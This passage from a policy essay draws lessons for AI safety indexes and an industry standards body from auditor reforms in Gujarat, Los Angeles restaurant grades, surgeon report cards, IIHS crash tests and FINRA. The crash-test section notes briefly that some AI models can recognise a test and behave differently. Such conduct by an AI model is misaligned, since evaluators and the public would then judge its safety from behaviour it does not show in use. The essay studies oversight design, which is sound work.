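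In the earlier calculation, a selfish auditor was lenient when $NF > pL$, that is, when the fees from keeping a client outweighed the expected loss from exposure. Random assignment removes most of $NF$, because a lenient report no longer wins future work. Repeat measurements raise $p$, the chance of exposure. An auditor who falsified reports at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a check, would have had an 89% chance of at least one check ($1-0.8^{10}$). At the same rate, an auditor with only two AI developers as clients would have a 36% chance, so AI audits would have to be checked much more often to deter falsification as well.

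The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still do no work. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for AI would therefore also need a way to check its auditors' work.

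Such checks would be harder to interpret in AI. Two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar pollution readings, but two teams testing an AI model may get very different results because one is better at eliciting the model's capabilities, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of dishonesty. AI auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields. They also warn that the gains in Gujarat might fade if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

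### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, two months after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now the result went on a card that most restaurants soon had to display in the window. Before the cards, only 25% of restaurants had the equivalent of an A, according to Choices, and inspectors could not punish violations at a restaurant that scored above 60. The cards therefore gave restaurants a reason to do better than the law required, which is also the aim of an AI index.

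Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before, but with the cards an A brought in 5% more than a B on average. Inspectors might have become more generous, so the researchers also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20%. This was their most important result because it suggested that the food had become safer.

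Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, identified. But when they collected more data, they found another explanation for it. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants at all, yet its salmonella cases fell just as fast:

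| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found the same apparent effect. When they used these counties as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

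In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation than such spillovers. Ho and colleagues had tested for spillovers and found no significant ones, and spillovers would not easily explain why cases fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998 but by only 20% in Los Angeles.

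Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so there is still evidence that the cards affected both, but there is no good evidence that fewer people became ill. Jin and Leslie thought it necessary to check hospital admissions as well as grades. Anyone who cites rising grades as proof that an AI index works is skipping that kind of check, and there is no comparable count for AI catastrophes.

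Customers also have less reason to reward a good AI grade. A diner who chooses a clean kitchen is less likely to get sick, but a company that buys from a careful AI developer bears only a tiny share of the catastrophic risk it helps to reduce. Leslie doubted that the lesson would apply everywhere, and warned that health insurers might chase the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

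Grades can be unreliable even when inspectors follow a detailed checklist. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) drew on more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. He concluded that inspectors in New York differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

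In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Early studies, nearly all about New York, found dramatic improvements in care. But they covered only patients who had the operation, and surgeons can influence which patients have it.

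Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 15% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about four patients die, a rate of 3.3%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the rate falls to 1%. But if a quarter of those 20 then die without surgery, six people have died instead of four. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have reduced the temptation to turn away the sickest, but a surgeon can see signs of illness that are not in the database.

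Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) dealt with this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals have less control over who arrives with a heart attack than surgeons have over whom they operate on. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards came out, surgeons did more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals also gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

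Patients and hospitals also became better matched, which was a benefit, but overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, although other surveys found little effect on decisions. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later. It also assumes that nothing else changed the treatment of heart patients in those two states at the time.

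AI developers can also avoid difficult cases. A developer that searches hard for dangerous abilities will find more of them and may look worse than one that barely searches. The Future of Life Institute reduces this problem by grading the tests as well as the results. A developer could also keep its riskiest model for internal use, where graders of released models can't test it. To do what Dranove and colleagues did, graders would need a list of every model a developer has trained, which no index has.

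### Crash tests above the legal minimum

American law sets minimum safety standards for new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, runs harder tests and publishes ratings, but it can't stop a car from going on sale. Of these examples, the IIHS is the closest to an AI index that operates alongside a law.

By 2012 nearly every car did well in IIHS's older frontal test, so IIHS added a new one. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its front, so the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. IIHS considers this more challenging than the federal government's head-on test, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. At first about 10% of cars were rated good and 40% poor. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters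 of those models then earned a good rating.

IIHS had been testing only the driver's side of cars. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for driver protection. For passenger protection, only one would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The poor one was a Toyota RAV4, whose cabin caved in 13 inches further than on the driver's side and whose door came open. Some of the cars looked the same on both sides but performed differently, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the side being tested.

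This result is bad for passengers, but it is unusually good evidence that ratings can change what companies do. The unrated side of a car is a natural comparison group because it comes from the same maker and year, and a new law or better technology should have improved both sides. The experiment suggested earlier for Stanford's transparency index, in which companies would know only half of the new indicators in advance, would create a similar comparison. However, IIHS tested only seven cars, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's side regardless of ratings.

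IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. It then began to rate the passenger's side and, as *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reports, required equal protection there for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars rated good. By 2023 nearly every car IIHS tested did well on both sides.

IIHS can also compare its ratings with deaths, which no AI grader can do. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal. The study covered all frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger.

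However, IIHS was evaluating its own programme. Its summary mentions adjustments for the car's type and weight and the driver's characteristics, but not for the car's age, and newer cars may have been safer for other reasons.

An AI index could copy IIHS by adding new tests when the old ones become too easy, and by sometimes testing abilities or safeguards without announcing them in advance. But some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently, which a car can't do. IIHS can also judge a car without knowing how its maker is run, whereas much of what AI graders want to assess happens inside the company.

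### FINRA's powers and record

Carmakers can ignore IIHS if they accept a bad rating, but the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, the model for the AI companies' planned standards body. FINRA's authority comes from a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act, which lets private associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their members. FINRA took on this role in 2007, when the main association of brokers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

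FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can block them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat, because a firm generally can't deal with the public without being a member.

It is hard to say how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because nearly all brokers must belong and there is no similar group of outsiders to compare them with. Critics point to the frauds it missed. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that FINRA staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed. FINRA and its predecessor had also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advice business, over which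 FINRA had no authority. An AI standards body that covered only released models could similarly miss problems with unreleased ones.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that expelling the firm without such a review was probably unconstitutional.

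Accounting also has a private regulator with a basis in law. In 2002, as Duflo and colleagues note, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

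A standards body founded by AI companies alone would lack most of FINRA's advantages. No law would require developers to join, and no public agency would have to approve the rules or hear appeals. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models out of its first assessments, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese news report. The body could write fines and expulsion into a contract with its members, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

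The founders could copy the Gujarat reforms without a law by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign their auditors, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. But the Gujarat plants that cleaned up were mostly those that risked closure or losing their electricity, and a private body would have no comparable power over a developer that left.
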